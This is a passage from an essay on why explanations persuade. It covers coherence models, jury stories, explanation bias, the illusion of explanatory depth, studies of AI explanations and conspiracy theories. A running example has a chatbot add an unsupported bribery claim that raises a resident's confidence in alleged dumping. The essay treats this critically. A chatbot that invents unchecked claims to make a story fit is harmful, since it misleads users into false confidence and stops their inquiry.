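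*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) treats each link between two claims as a constraint on what to believe. Accepting both claims or rejecting both satisfies a positive constraint, while accepting only one satisfies a negative constraint. Accepting dumping and rejecting the heat wave satisfies five of the six constraints, but so does the reverse. Coherence therefore gives the resident no reason to prefer either.

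The chatbot now proposes that dumping and bribery together explain the resignation. This adds three positive constraints, which link dumping, bribery and the resignation to one another, and two negative ones, because an ordinary retirement competes with both dumping and bribery. The chatbot's story satisfies nine of the eleven constraints, while the heat wave with an ordinary retirement satisfies eight. On a plain count, adding the unsupported bribe has broken the tie in favour of dumping.

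The penalty for extra hypotheses removes this lead. Because the new explanation needs two hypotheses, its links have half the usual weight, 0.02 each. Each account's score is the sum of the sizes of the weights on its satisfied constraints, with every conflict at its full 0.06. Both accounts score 0.36 out of a possible 0.44. Before the bribe, the best score was 0.22 out of 0.26. The share of the total weight that the resident can satisfy has fallen from 0.85 to 0.82, even though the story seems to tie everything together.

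However, ECHO's updating doesn't end in a tie. The table shows roughly where the hypotheses settle without the bribe, with the bribe, and with both the bribe and a weather station's record of a heat wave.

| Hypothesis | Without the bribe | With the bribe | With the bribe and a weather record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumping | 0.17 | 0.63 | −0.52 |
| Bribery | not in the network | 0.51 | −0.43 |
| Heat wave | 0.17 | −0.25 | 0.64 |
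| Ordinary retirement | 0.29 | −0.50 | 0.60 |

Dumping now has a higher activation than its rivals because it receives activation from both observations and from the bribe, while each rival receives it from one observation. Activation is not a probability, so 0.63 doesn't mean a 63% chance of dumping. But Bayes's theorem does not allow a change in belief like the rise from 0.17 here, since the resident has learned nothing about the plant. If people judge fit in roughly the way ECHO does, a chatbot can make them more confident in a claim by adding a second claim that nobody has checked.

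The last column shows the effect of data priority. A recorded heat wave has its own link to the evidence unit, which is enough for it to beat the whole story. The bribe has no such link as long as the resident treats it as a hypothesis. If the resident instead took the chatbot's statement as a report that someone saw money change hands, the bribe would gain its own link, and the story would beat the heat wave by 0.40 to 0.36 even with the penalty.

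The order in which people consider the hypotheses may matter too. Thagard and Verbeurgt describe a simpler method that takes claims one at a time and accepts each if doing so satisfies more weight than rejecting it. On the river network, this method accepts whichever account the resident considers first, whether that is dumping and bribery or the heat wave and the retirement, and rejects the other. Thagard and Verbeurgt think this is a poor way to work out coherence but suspect that people with limited attention and memory sometimes use it. A chatbot that offers a single story determines which account these people consider first.

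It is unclear how closely ECHO resembles human thinking. Thagard and Verbeurgt cite three studies in which activation levels from networks of this kind correlated strongly with people's confidence in explanations or stereotypes. But Thagard chose the default weights because they make networks settle quickly, and a person has to decide beforehand what explains what. ECHO has the advantage of needing much less information than a probabilistic network. In the largest case Thagard reports, Copernicus against Ptolemy, the network has 143 propositions. A standard probabilistic network for the same case would need 45,348 conditional probabilities, and ECHO's links could directly supply 469 of them. People may judge by fit because they don't have all these probabilities and so can't do the full calculation.

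### Stories in the jury room

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie studied how jurors make sense of scattered facts. In their story model, jurors turn the evidence into a causal story, learn from the judge which verdicts are possible, and choose the verdict that best matches the story.

*juries and stories* (2011), a post on the psychology of fiction blog OnFiction, describes an experiment in which people reached a verdict and then tried to recognise 119 items of evidence. Those who voted guilty remembered more items from the prosecution's story, and also claimed to remember more items that the story implied but nobody had presented. Those who voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story. This is good evidence that jurors build stories, but they might have built them to justify verdicts they had already reached.

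Pennington and Hastie's second experiment addresses that objection by changing the order of the evidence. In it, 130 students each heard one of four versions of a taped trial. Each side's evidence came either in the order of the events or witness by witness, much as in the original trial. When only the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events, 78% of the students voted guilty, compared with 31% when only the defence's did. The evidence was the same in every version, so the 47-point gap strongly suggests that a story is easier to believe when it is easier to follow. Each version had only about 30 listeners, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

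In later experiments, Pennington and Hastie again found that an easier story changed verdicts, even though people remembered the evidence equally well in every condition. This suggests that a clear order doesn't persuade people just by helping them remember the evidence. The story model worked best when people gave one judgment at the end of the case. When they gave a judgment after each block of evidence, a model in which they adjusted a running estimate described them better. The resident might therefore be less open to the chatbot's story after deciding how strongly each fact supports the claim of dumping.

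Steven Sloman found a similar effect with single statements in 1994. He asked people how likely various statements were, first alone and then given a related fact. Learning that many ex-convicts work as bodyguards made people more willing to believe that many war veterans do, presumably because experience of fighting explains both. When the fact and the statement had different explanations, the fact made the statement seem less likely. For example, learning that many ex-convicts are unemployed made people less willing to believe that many war veterans are. Sloman thought the explanation for the fact crowded out the explanation for the statement, much as competing hypotheses do in ECHO.

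Fit can also change how people see the evidence. In experiments that Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon published in 1999, participants decided a lawsuit in which a software company blamed its collapse on an investor's message on an online bulletin board. They had earlier rated the disputed points in separate short passages unrelated to the case. One point was whether such a board is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. By the time they reached a verdict, their ratings had shifted to agree with it, so most of the arguments seemed to favour the side they chose.

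Researchers call this a coherence shift, and ECHO's two-way links would produce it, because activation flows back from an accepted hypothesis to the evidence for it. The shift is a mistake by the standards of probability, because the likelihood ratio of the dead fish doesn't depend on the resident's opinion of the plant. A resident who suspects dumping because of the fish, then sees the fish as stronger evidence and grows more suspicious as a result, counts the same evidence twice.

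### Assuming a claim in order to explain it

*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 study in which Lee Ross and colleagues gave participants the case histories of psychiatric patients. They then asked participants to explain why a patient might later have done something in particular, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Participants thought the event more likely after explaining it, even though they knew it was hypothetical.

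Studies have found this explanation bias in predictions about elections, sport and people's own performance. In one study that Hirt and Markman cite, people who had explained a theory about social behaviour remained more confident in it a week later. In a case like Ross's, the effect can't be a sensible response to new information, because the experimenters had told participants nothing about what the patient really did.

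The usual account is that explaining an outcome makes reasons for it easier to remember, and people judge an outcome as likely when reasons for it come readily to mind. Koehler's 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, instead emphasizes that to explain a hypothesis, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it would account for the evidence. While they do so, they search for and interpret information as if the hypothesis were true, and they neglect the alternatives. On this view, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true, including simply imagining it, should raise their confidence in it.

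A resident who asks the chatbot "Why is the plant dumping waste?" has already assumed that it is, and an answer that accepts this assumption doesn't prompt the resident to question it. On Koehler's account, a good fit is also so misleading here because the resident judges how well dumping would explain what happened to the fish, which is useful to know, but no longer asks how well a heat wave would explain it.

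### Do people mistake explanations for evidence?

A simpler possibility is that people can't tell an explanation from evidence. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn found signs of this in interviews for her 1991 book *The Skills of Argument*, as summarised in *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Reasoning* (Brem and Rips, 1995). Kuhn asked people why some children fail at school and how they would prove their answer. Someone might say that parents' lack of interest causes failure and, when asked for proof, describe how it does so. Kuhn called this pseudoevidence because it gives a plausible account of cause and effect without showing that the cause operates. A comparison between the children of involved and uninvolved parents would be genuine evidence.

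In Kuhn's study, only 66% of the college-educated participants and 29% of the others offered any genuine evidence on school failure, a subject they said they knew well. They did worse on less familiar subjects. Kuhn later gave them written information on the same subjects. Some of it was too thin to support any conclusion, and some contained strong expert evidence for several causes at once. In both cases, participants tended to say it supported only their original opinion.

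Brem and Rips suspected that people lacked facts rather than being confused about what counts as evidence. They asked 20 people with at least two years of college for their opinions on 16 issues and for evidence to support them. Half answered a question like Kuhn's, and the other half described the ideal evidence they would give if they could get any information they wanted. Genuine evidence made up 34.8% of the classifiable answers in the first group and 57.6% in the second. Many people evidently know what evidence would look like but give an explanation when they don't have any.

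Even with unlimited imaginary resources, participants often gave a general causal story, and both groups rated such stories at about 3.8 out of 7. In a second experiment, 24 students rated evidence that the experimenters had written. They rated genuine evidence no higher than explanations, with averages of 3.86 and 4.13 out of 7, even though the genuine evidence included field studies with random assignment. The difference was only marginally significant.

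The students in that experiment saw only one piece of support for each opinion, so they had nothing to compare it with. In a longer series of experiments in 2000, the same two psychologists concluded that many people distinguish explanations from evidence but rely on unsupported explanations when evidence is scarce or absent. Merely mentioning a source of data changed how participants rated explanations and evidence, and which of the two they produced. When asked directly, participants could also consider how easy it would be to get evidence on a question.

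This makes the habit more reasonable than Kuhn's results suggest. A parent whose child is failing can't randomly assign teachers, and acting on a plausible mechanism may be better than doing nothing. But it also means people rely on explanations most when they are least able to check them. The resident, who has no water samples, is likely to accept a fluent account of bribery in place of that evidence.

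### What an explanation suggests about its source

In most of these studies, people wrote their own explanations. Chatbot users receive explanations from another source, and may reasonably ask whether that source is reliable. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, tested this in five experiments with everyday subjects. One claim was that the Black Death ended mostly because of quarantines. The explanation was that people stayed away from the infected, left home only when necessary, and fled to the country if they could afford it. The table shows average confidence in the claims, from 0 to 100.

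| Experiment by Tešić and Hahn | Participants | Claim alone | Claim with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no named speaker | 130 | 58.9 | 70.0 |
| 2: speaker in a dialogue | 52 | 51.0 | 61.7 |
| 3: as in 2, but with one question per person | 121 | 53.8 | 69.6 |
| 4: novice speaker | 161 in all | 48.5 | 60.5 |
| 4: expert speaker | | 67.3 | 73.3 |
| 5: novice speaker | 959 in all | 49.0 | 60.3 |
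| 5: expert speaker | | 64.8 | 70.0 |

Explanations raised confidence in the claim every time, and they also made the speaker seem more reliable. In the second experiment, the average reliability rating was 45.0 without an explanation and 58.4 with one. Once Tešić and Hahn accounted for these ratings, the explanation had no separate effect on confidence. They estimated that about 90% of the effect came from the speaker seeming more reliable. People might have copied one rating into the other, so each participant in the third experiment gave only one of the two, and explanations still raised both.

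The fourth and fifth experiments varied the speaker's expertise. For example, the person explaining vaccines was either an immunologist or a subway operator. In the larger fifth experiment, an explanation added about 11 points for novices and 5 for experts, a significant difference. A novice who explained the claim was nearly as convincing as an expert who only stated it.

These results could reflect rational reasoning. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a speaker knows the subject, that speakers who know it are right 90% of the time, and that the others are right 50% of the time. A listener should then be 70% confident in what the speaker says. If 60% of speakers who know the subject can explain such a claim well, but only 20% of the others can, a good explanation raises the chance that the speaker knows the subject to 75%, and the listener's confidence in the claim should rise to 80%.

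That 10-point rise is close to what Tešić and Hahn observed, and it can occur even if people don't confuse explanation with evidence. By the same reasoning, the effect should be smaller for experts. If the chance that the speaker knows the subject is already 0.9, an explanation should raise confidence only from 0.86 to about 0.89.

The experiments don't prove that people reason this way. The first one attributed each claim to a "popular belief" rather than a particular speaker, yet the explanation still added 11 points. The link between confidence and perceived reliability could also run the other way, because people tend to judge a source more reliable when it says something they already find likely. Varying the speaker's expertise shows that reliability affects confidence, but not that explanations work by changing perceived reliability. Tešić and Hahn also used only explanations that earlier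 participants had rated good, and they suggest that poor ones might lower confidence.

It may be rational to believe a person's claim more once they have explained it, because explaining a subject is harder for people who don't know it. This reasoning applies poorly to language models, since a fluent model may explain false claims almost as well as true ones. Someone who has learned from years of conversation that people who explain things well usually know about them would be misapplying that rule to a model.

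### Explaining a different outcome

If explaining a claim leads people to assume it is true, explaining an alternative might undo that effect. Psychologists call this counter-explanation, and Hirt and Markman tested it in three studies.

The first study used two firefighters' responses to a test of risk preference. One firefighter was successful and the other was not, and the responses were balanced so that risk-taking bore no relation to success. Students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, why they might make worse ones, or why risk-taking might not matter. Some also explained a second of these possibilities, and a control group explained none. All 307 students in the analysis then rated the relationship between risk-taking and success from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning no relationship.

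The control group averaged 8.24. Students who explained only a positive relationship averaged 10.12, and those who explained only a negative one averaged 5.87. Every group that gave two explanations averaged between 8.24 and 8.93, statistically indistinguishable from the control group, regardless of which two relationships they explained or in what order.

This result is impressive, but the correct answer was 7. The second explanation only returned students to what they would have believed without either explanation. That included the belief that risk-takers make better firefighters, which the data didn't support. A single explanation also didn't make students more confident in their ratings, so those it misled couldn't tell from their confidence that they had been misled.

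Hirt and Markman argue that a second explanation makes people realise that the outcome is less predictable than they thought, which leads them to imagine other possibilities. In the second study, 548 students read about two high-school football teams and explained a narrow or a convincing win for one of them. Explaining a second outcome removed the bias even when that outcome was the same team winning by a different margin. These students' memory of the facts still favoured that team more than the control group's did, so balanced memory can't have corrected their predictions. Hirt and Markman admit that much of the support for their account comes from finding no difference between groups, which is weaker evidence than finding one.

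The third study is a clearer test because it includes a second explanation that ought to fail. In it, 115 baseball fans estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would win their division in 1993.

| What the fans explained | Estimated chance of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by another team they chose | 45% |
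| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

The Florida Marlins were in their first season, and the control group ranked them last. Explaining how the Marlins might win did almost nothing to reduce the bias. An alternative seems to weaken belief in the original claim only if people can take it seriously. Knowledge also helped. Among fans who explained only an Expos win, those who knew more about baseball gave lower estimates.

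The resident could use the same method by asking the chatbot to explain the dead fish without any dumping. These participants had to think of the reasons themselves, so their results don't show whether readers benefit when an AI writes both sides. The Marlins result suggests that the choice of alternative would matter whether the reader or the AI came up with it. If the summer had been hot, a heat wave could make the resident less sure of the dumping, but if the chatbot offered only a far-fetched alternative, such as a secret poisoner, the resident might remain almost as sure as before.

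## Does feeling that one understands show that one does?

People tend to become surer that something happened after explaining why it might have, as Hirt and Markman's students did, but trying to explain how something works often leaves them less sure that they understand it. The chatbot's story may leave the resident feeling that they now see how the plant got away with dumping. That feeling could be wrong because the story is false, or because the resident doesn't understand even the story and couldn't say how a plant could bypass its own waste treatment for months.

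### Explaining a zipper

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think one understands how something works until asked to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items such as can openers and zippers. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of these. They then tried to answer a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could answer, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

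People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. They overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This is probably because people soon find out when they can't name a capital, but they can use a zipper without noticing that they don't know how it works.

This result has held up. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with a total of 607 people.

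The usual explanation for the drop in ratings, that people notice gaps in their knowledge of the thing they are explaining, probably accounts for only part of it. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three preregistered studies in which trying to explain one thing also lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of unrelated things. After trying to explain a zipper, people said they knew less about how snow forms. Thinking about zippers is unlikely to reveal a gap in anyone's knowledge of snow, so part of the drop probably has a more general cause, such as a humbler view of one's own knowledge or a stricter reading of the scale.

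People may also overrate their understanding at first partly because they answer an easier question. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair a phone with it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts interact. In one experiment, people who saw a device's internal parts rated their understanding lower than people who saw the whole device from outside. The resident may likewise know how to use the chatbot's story, for instance in a letter to the council, without knowing how the dumping would have worked.

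### Do opinions change as well?

If people hold strong opinions partly because they overrate their understanding, having to explain a policy might make them more moderate. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested this with 198 Americans and six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After each person explained how two of the policies work, the average rating people gave their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7.

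The researchers measured extremity as the distance between a person's position and the middle of a seven-point scale, so it could range from 0 to 3. Among the 87 people who gave their positions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. These people might have felt obliged to sound more moderate after a poor explanation, so the other 111 gave their positions only after explaining. Their average extremity was 1.19.

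This seems to conflict with the older finding that explaining an outcome makes people believe in it more. Fernbach and colleagues think the effect depends on the kind of explaining, because people can draw on values or hearsay to list reasons for a position, but have to confront what they don't know when they describe a mechanism. In their second experiment, which analyzed data from 112 people, describing the mechanism moderated opinions and listing reasons did not. In their third, 92 people could donate a 20-cent bonus to a group campaigning on the policy. Among those with the strongest initial views, people who had described the mechanism were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons.

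Larger studies have not reproduced the effect on opinions. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. People again said they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions were just as extreme as before. Asking people to justify their existing beliefs did strengthen those beliefs, as in the older research.

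Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, ran three more replications and extensions and found that people took more extreme positions when they set out their understanding of a policy. In its entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists both papers as failures to replicate the original. Several of the original comparisons had only just reached statistical significance, so the larger studies are a better guide. There is good evidence that felt understanding falls, but not that this makes people more moderate.

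### A feeling that ends inquiry

These experiments compare how well people think they understand something with how well they can explain it. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout asks whether the feeling of understanding is a good sign that an explanation is true. He argues that the feeling is a kind of confidence that a question has been answered, and that hindsight and overconfidence inflate it.

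Hindsight makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were. They later asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered their estimates as more accurate than they had been, and 84% showed this bias after three to six months. Explanations encourage the same mistake because they also start from a known outcome. Investigators may trace a plane crash to a tired crew, bad weather and a misunderstanding over the radio, but these are too common to predict the next crash.

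Trout cites a 1977 experiment as evidence of overconfidence. People named the more frequent causes of death and gave odds that they were right. Those who put the odds at 100 to 1 should have been right about 99% of the time but were right 73% of the time. Even at odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time. Trout sees no reason to think people do better when they answer "why" questions. The history of science suggests they often don't. Galen was satisfied with black bile as the cause of melancholy, and Ptolemy with an Earth at the centre of the universe.

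Trout also suggests that people stop looking for other explanations once they have this feeling. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen develops this idea in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021). Nobody has time to investigate everything thoroughly, so people treat a feeling of clarity as a sign that they have done enough. Real understanding makes it easier to categorise things, see connections, produce new explanations and pass them on. Someone who wants to mislead people can offer them a system of ideas that produces the same sense of ease. Because the system doesn't have to be accurate, its designer can make it feel clearer than the truth, and people stop asking questions before they find the flaws.

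Nguyen has deliberate manipulators in mind, but a chatbot can have the same effect just by answering the resident's question. If the answer makes the sale, the fish and the resignation suddenly seem connected, the resident may stop inquiring and never ask for a water test.

### When the feeling is right

Both arguments have to allow for the many satisfying explanations that are also correct. Trout concedes that Darwin found natural selection a satisfying explanation of species, and that the physicist Jean Perrin was struck by how well the evidence for molecules fitted together. Trout replies that the feeling accompanied false theories too, and that overconfidence helps false beliefs persist just as it helps true ones spread. Perrin's confidence also rested on more than a feeling, since very different methods of measurement had all given the same value.

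Still, Trout goes too far in claiming that the sense of understanding isn't even positively correlated with accuracy. The people who gave the longest odds in the 1977 experiment were far too confident, but they were right more often than those who gave odds of 100 to 1. Rozenblit and Keil also found that people judged their knowledge fairly well where daily life had given them feedback. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) draws on Keil's experiments for the more modest claim that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding, and that this may happen in science too.

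The reply weakens Nguyen's argument less, because that argument works best if the feeling of clarity is right often enough for people to rely on it. If the feeling were usually wrong, people would learn to ignore it, and nobody would gain much by imitating it.

How much a feeling of understanding should count as evidence for an explanation depends on where the explanation came from. If a careful teacher's true explanations feel clear much more often than the mistaken ones, the feeling is some evidence that an explanation is true. It is much weaker evidence when the explanation comes from a fluent language model that can make false claims seem almost as clear as true ones.

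### After an AI has done the explaining

In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after trying to write an explanation themselves. When a chatbot writes the explanation, people may never find out what they can't explain. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that people seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone else explains something to them. They assume that if they understand it at one level, such as what they can observe, they also understand the underlying mechanism. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* says that people may feel they already know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that easier access will make the illusion worse.

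In an early test with AI, reported in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik and colleagues (2021) gave people without technical training a spreadsheet-like display of how much each piece of information had pushed a model's prediction up or down. They ran one study with 40 people and another with 107 online workers. Each explanation covered a single prediction, so users had to work out for themselves how the model behaved in general. Their sense of understanding fell when the researchers examined it, much as people's sense of understanding zippers does.

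Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether explanations help people notice what an AI system cannot do. The systems answered questions about pictures, and for half of the items the researchers removed the colour from the picture before giving it to the system. They chose only questions that the systems answered correctly with colour and wrongly without it. Participants saw the colour version and didn't know about the change. Of the 160 participants, half saw only the answers and half also saw the explanations. In principle the explanations could have exposed the fault. For example, one system, given a picture without colour, answered that a summer scene showed autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry".

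Explanations didn't make the limitation clearer to participants. They generally made the systems seem more competent, whether or not the systems could see colour. Participants rated the systems rather than their own understanding, so this is not quite the illusion of explanatory depth. It does show that an explanation can leave users with a wrong idea of what a system can do. The systems were much weaker than current chatbots and were built specifically to explain answers about pictures.

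Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested what nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students learned from practising mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot helped during practice, but its users scored 17% lower than the students who had practised without AI in a later exam that everyone took without it. They didn't think they had learned less. Students who had used the version with hints thought it had improved their exam results, but it had not. This is the clearest evidence here of a gap between felt and tested learning, though many students used the ordinary chatbot to get answers, so they may have learned less because they skipped the work rather than because they read explanations.

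People can also misjudge their results while they are still using AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had 246 people use an AI on 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population that worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

An AI explanation doesn't always create an illusion of understanding. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models versus Web Search on Depth of Learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people learned about a practical topic, such as growing vegetables, and then wrote advice on it. People who had read an AI's summary wrote thinner and less original advice than people who had followed web links, even when the underlying facts were the same. They also reported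 that their knowledge was shallower, so they could tell that they had learned less. One possible reason is that people notice how much effort they put into learning, and reading a ready-made summary takes very little.

### Understanding a claim and believing it

None of this shows that people who overrate their understanding of a claim also become more confident that it is true. The resident might feel sure they understand how a plant could release waste through a storm drain and still think it unlikely that this one did. They might also admit to knowing no chemistry and still trust a laboratory's report of solvent in the river.

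Fernbach and colleagues reported the best direct evidence of a link, but it is weak. In their first experiment, people whose ratings of their understanding fell further tended to hold less extreme positions afterwards, but the correlation was only −0.19. People who already held moderate views may simply have been more willing to admit ignorance. In the second experiment, the fall in rated understanding correlated at −0.34 with the change in extremity, among 47 people. The researchers think that explaining made people uncertain, and that uncertainty made them more moderate. But a position on a flat tax depends on what people value as well as on what they think the tax would do, so it isn't a credence.

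In the replications, felt understanding fell but opinions did not change, which counts against a strong link between the two. *I Know That I Know Nothing* (Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo), which reports a preregistered experiment with 296 people, also found no support for the idea that reducing people's confidence in their understanding of policies would weaken their prejudice against groups with different views. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* (Humiston, 2023) argues that showing people they understand less than they think can even make it harder to change their minds. But all of these studies tried to lower felt understanding, whereas a chatbot's explanation would raise it. Gaining a feeling of understanding might make people more confident in a claim even if losing that feeling does not make them less confident.

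According to PsyPost, a news site that covers psychology, Light and colleagues found that people who were more opposed to a COVID-19 vaccine tended to claim a better understanding of how it would work but did worse on a 23-question science test. A further study of 695 people in September 2020 found a similar pattern for policies to limit the spread of the virus. People may have rejected the vaccine because they overrated their understanding, or they may have rejected it first and then wanted to feel well informed.

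Other experiments suggest that an explanation's appeal affects how well people think they understand something more than it affects their decisions. Across 60 experiments, adding irrelevant neuroscience to a text had a mild effect overall. The effect was larger on how satisfying or comprehensible people found an explanation than on mock jurors' verdicts.

Felt understanding and credence could also rise together because both depend on what people think of the source. Speakers in Tešić and Hahn's experiments seemed more reliable once they had explained a claim, and the systems that Sieker and colleagues tested seemed more competent when they gave explanations. A resident who thinks better of a chatbot after reading its explanation might both feel better informed and believe the claim more, without either change causing the other. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to measure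 felt understanding, tested understanding and credence in the same readers, before and after they read explanations of both true and false claims.

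## What do conspiracy theories show about explanations that connect everything?

Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of a historical event by the secret actions of a fairly small group. The chatbot's story about the owners and the inspector comes close to being one. Well-known conspiracy theories connect much more, often including events that seem unrelated. If fit persuades people, these theories are a good place to look for its effects.

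### Four parts of an explanation's probability

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, use Bayes's theorem to separate the qualities that people value in an explanation. Let E be an explanation and x the known facts, x_1 to x_n. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes's theorem into addition:

log P(E | x) = Σ_i log P(x_i | E) + log [P(x | E) / Π_i P(x_i | E)] + Σ_i log T_i(E) + log π(E) + constant

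The constant is the same for every explanation, so it makes no difference when comparing them. The other terms, in order, are:

- Descriptiveness: how well the explanation predicts each fact on its own.
- Co-explanation: how much better the explanation predicts the facts jointly than it predicts them one by one. For two facts, the ratio inside the logarithm is Shogenji's measure of coherence, calculated as if the explanation were true.
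- Theoretical values, T_i(E): merits that someone can judge before seeing the facts, such as simplicity.
- Contextual factors, π(E): background knowledge, such as how often companies bribe inspectors.

The last two terms make up the explanation's prior probability.

Suppose the resident hears a rumour that the plant's owners secretly pay several town officials. That year the inspector resigns and the council cancels a public meeting about the river. Each event had a probability of 0.3 whether or not the rumour is true. But if it is true, the same people are behind both events, and the probability that both happen is 0.25. If it is false, they happen together only by coincidence, with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The resident's prior for the rumour is 0.02. In natural logarithms, the sum looks like this:

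| | Rumour true | Rumour false |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | −2.41 | −2.41 |
| Co-explanation | 1.02 | 0 |
| Prior | −3.91 | −0.02 |
| Total | −5.30 | −2.43 |

Bayes's theorem gives the same result in ordinary probabilities:

P(rumour | both events) = (0.02 × 0.25) / (0.02 × 0.25 + 0.98 × 0.09) = 0.005 / 0.0932 ≈ 0.05

A reader who ignores the prior, and so treats the rumour as equally likely to be true or false beforehand, will get 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09), or about 0.74.

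Neither event is evidence for the rumour by itself, but the two together have a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. Co-explanation is therefore a legitimate reason to believe something, and here it should more than double the resident's credence. People observed both the resignation and the cancelled meeting, whereas the bribe in the chatbot's story gave no such support because nobody had observed a bribe.

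Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that conspiracy theorists may give co-explanation too much weight compared with the other terms. In the example, a reader would have to give co-explanation nearly four times its proper weight to think the rumour as likely to be true as false. Kish (2021), in *Making Sense of Explanations*, quotes Wojtowicz comparing conspiracy theories to unhealthy snacks, which satisfy a preference for salt, fat and sugar at the expense of other nutrients.

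The calculation also assumes the resident didn't pick out these two events afterwards. Suppose ten events could have looked suspicious, each with a probability of 0.3, and a neighbour tells the resident about any two that happen. If the rumour is false and the events are independent, at least two of them will still happen about 85% of the time. Learning only that the neighbour found such a pair should raise the resident's credence from 0.02 to 0.023 at most. A chatbot asked to support a claim can choose facts in the same way, and the user may never learn what it left out.

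### Facts that the official account leaves out

Conspiracy theorists often start from what Keeley calls errant data, which are either facts that the official account doesn't explain or claims that would contradict it if true. Keeley's main example is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people. Early news reports suggested that the federal firearms agency had received a warning, and a book questioning the official account claimed that none of the agency's staff were in the building. The official account explained neither point. Timothy McVeigh, who was convicted of the bombing, also drove away in a car without visible licence plates, which seems too careless for the ringleader of such a plot.

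In one popular theory, the agency was watching the bombers, failed to stop them, and then framed McVeigh to hide its mistake. This theory accounts for everything the official story explains, and for the errant data too. Keeley thinks that explaining so much gives conspiracy theories much of their appeal, but that it is less of a merit than it looks. Reports are sometimes wrong and people sometimes behave strangely, so a theory that fits all the available data must also fit the errors, and even the best possible theory should leave some of the data unexplained.

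Critics often complain that no evidence could ever refute a conspiracy theory. Keeley thinks this is unfair, because investigators of a real conspiracy face people who are trying to mislead them. An investigator who gave up at the first contrary evidence would have missed both Watergate, which Richard Nixon tried to hide, and the Iran-Contra affair, which Oliver North tried to hide. In Iran-Contra, US officials secretly used money from arms sales to Iran to fund Nicaraguan rebels.

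Keeley's own objection is that the theory has to keep growing. When the FBI investigated the bombing and reported no plot by the firearms agency, believers had to add the FBI to the conspiracy, then journalists, who must have found out and kept quiet. Each addition lowers the theory's prior probability and requires more distrust of the institutions that people depend on for nearly everything they know. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that such a theory seems simple because everything leads back to one group, but it needs an elaborate web of hidden connections to link everything to that group.

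Keeley goes too far, though, in allowing that conspiracy theorists should count missing or contrary evidence in their favour. An investigation is very likely to clear officials who are innocent, so it can't be much more likely to clear guilty ones, however good their cover-up. Suppose that the resident's credence in the rumour is 0.05 and that three independent investigations clear the officials. Even if each had a 60% chance of clearing guilty officials, compared with a 95% chance of clearing innocent ones, the resident's credence should fall to about 0.013. A cover-up can make a clean report nearly worthless as evidence of innocence, but it can't turn the report into good evidence of guilt. (Proof that officials had forged the report would be different.)

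### Do believers overvalue connections?

If Wojtowicz and DeDeo are right about weights, people who believe conspiracy theories should prefer explanations with more co-explanation. Hattersley, Orchinik and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Preferences for descriptiveness and co-explanation in evaluating explanations*, tested this with 109 students, who played doctors treating aliens. Each alien had three symptoms and had caught one of two variants of a virus. The students had to decide which one, using records of 19 earlier patients with each variant.

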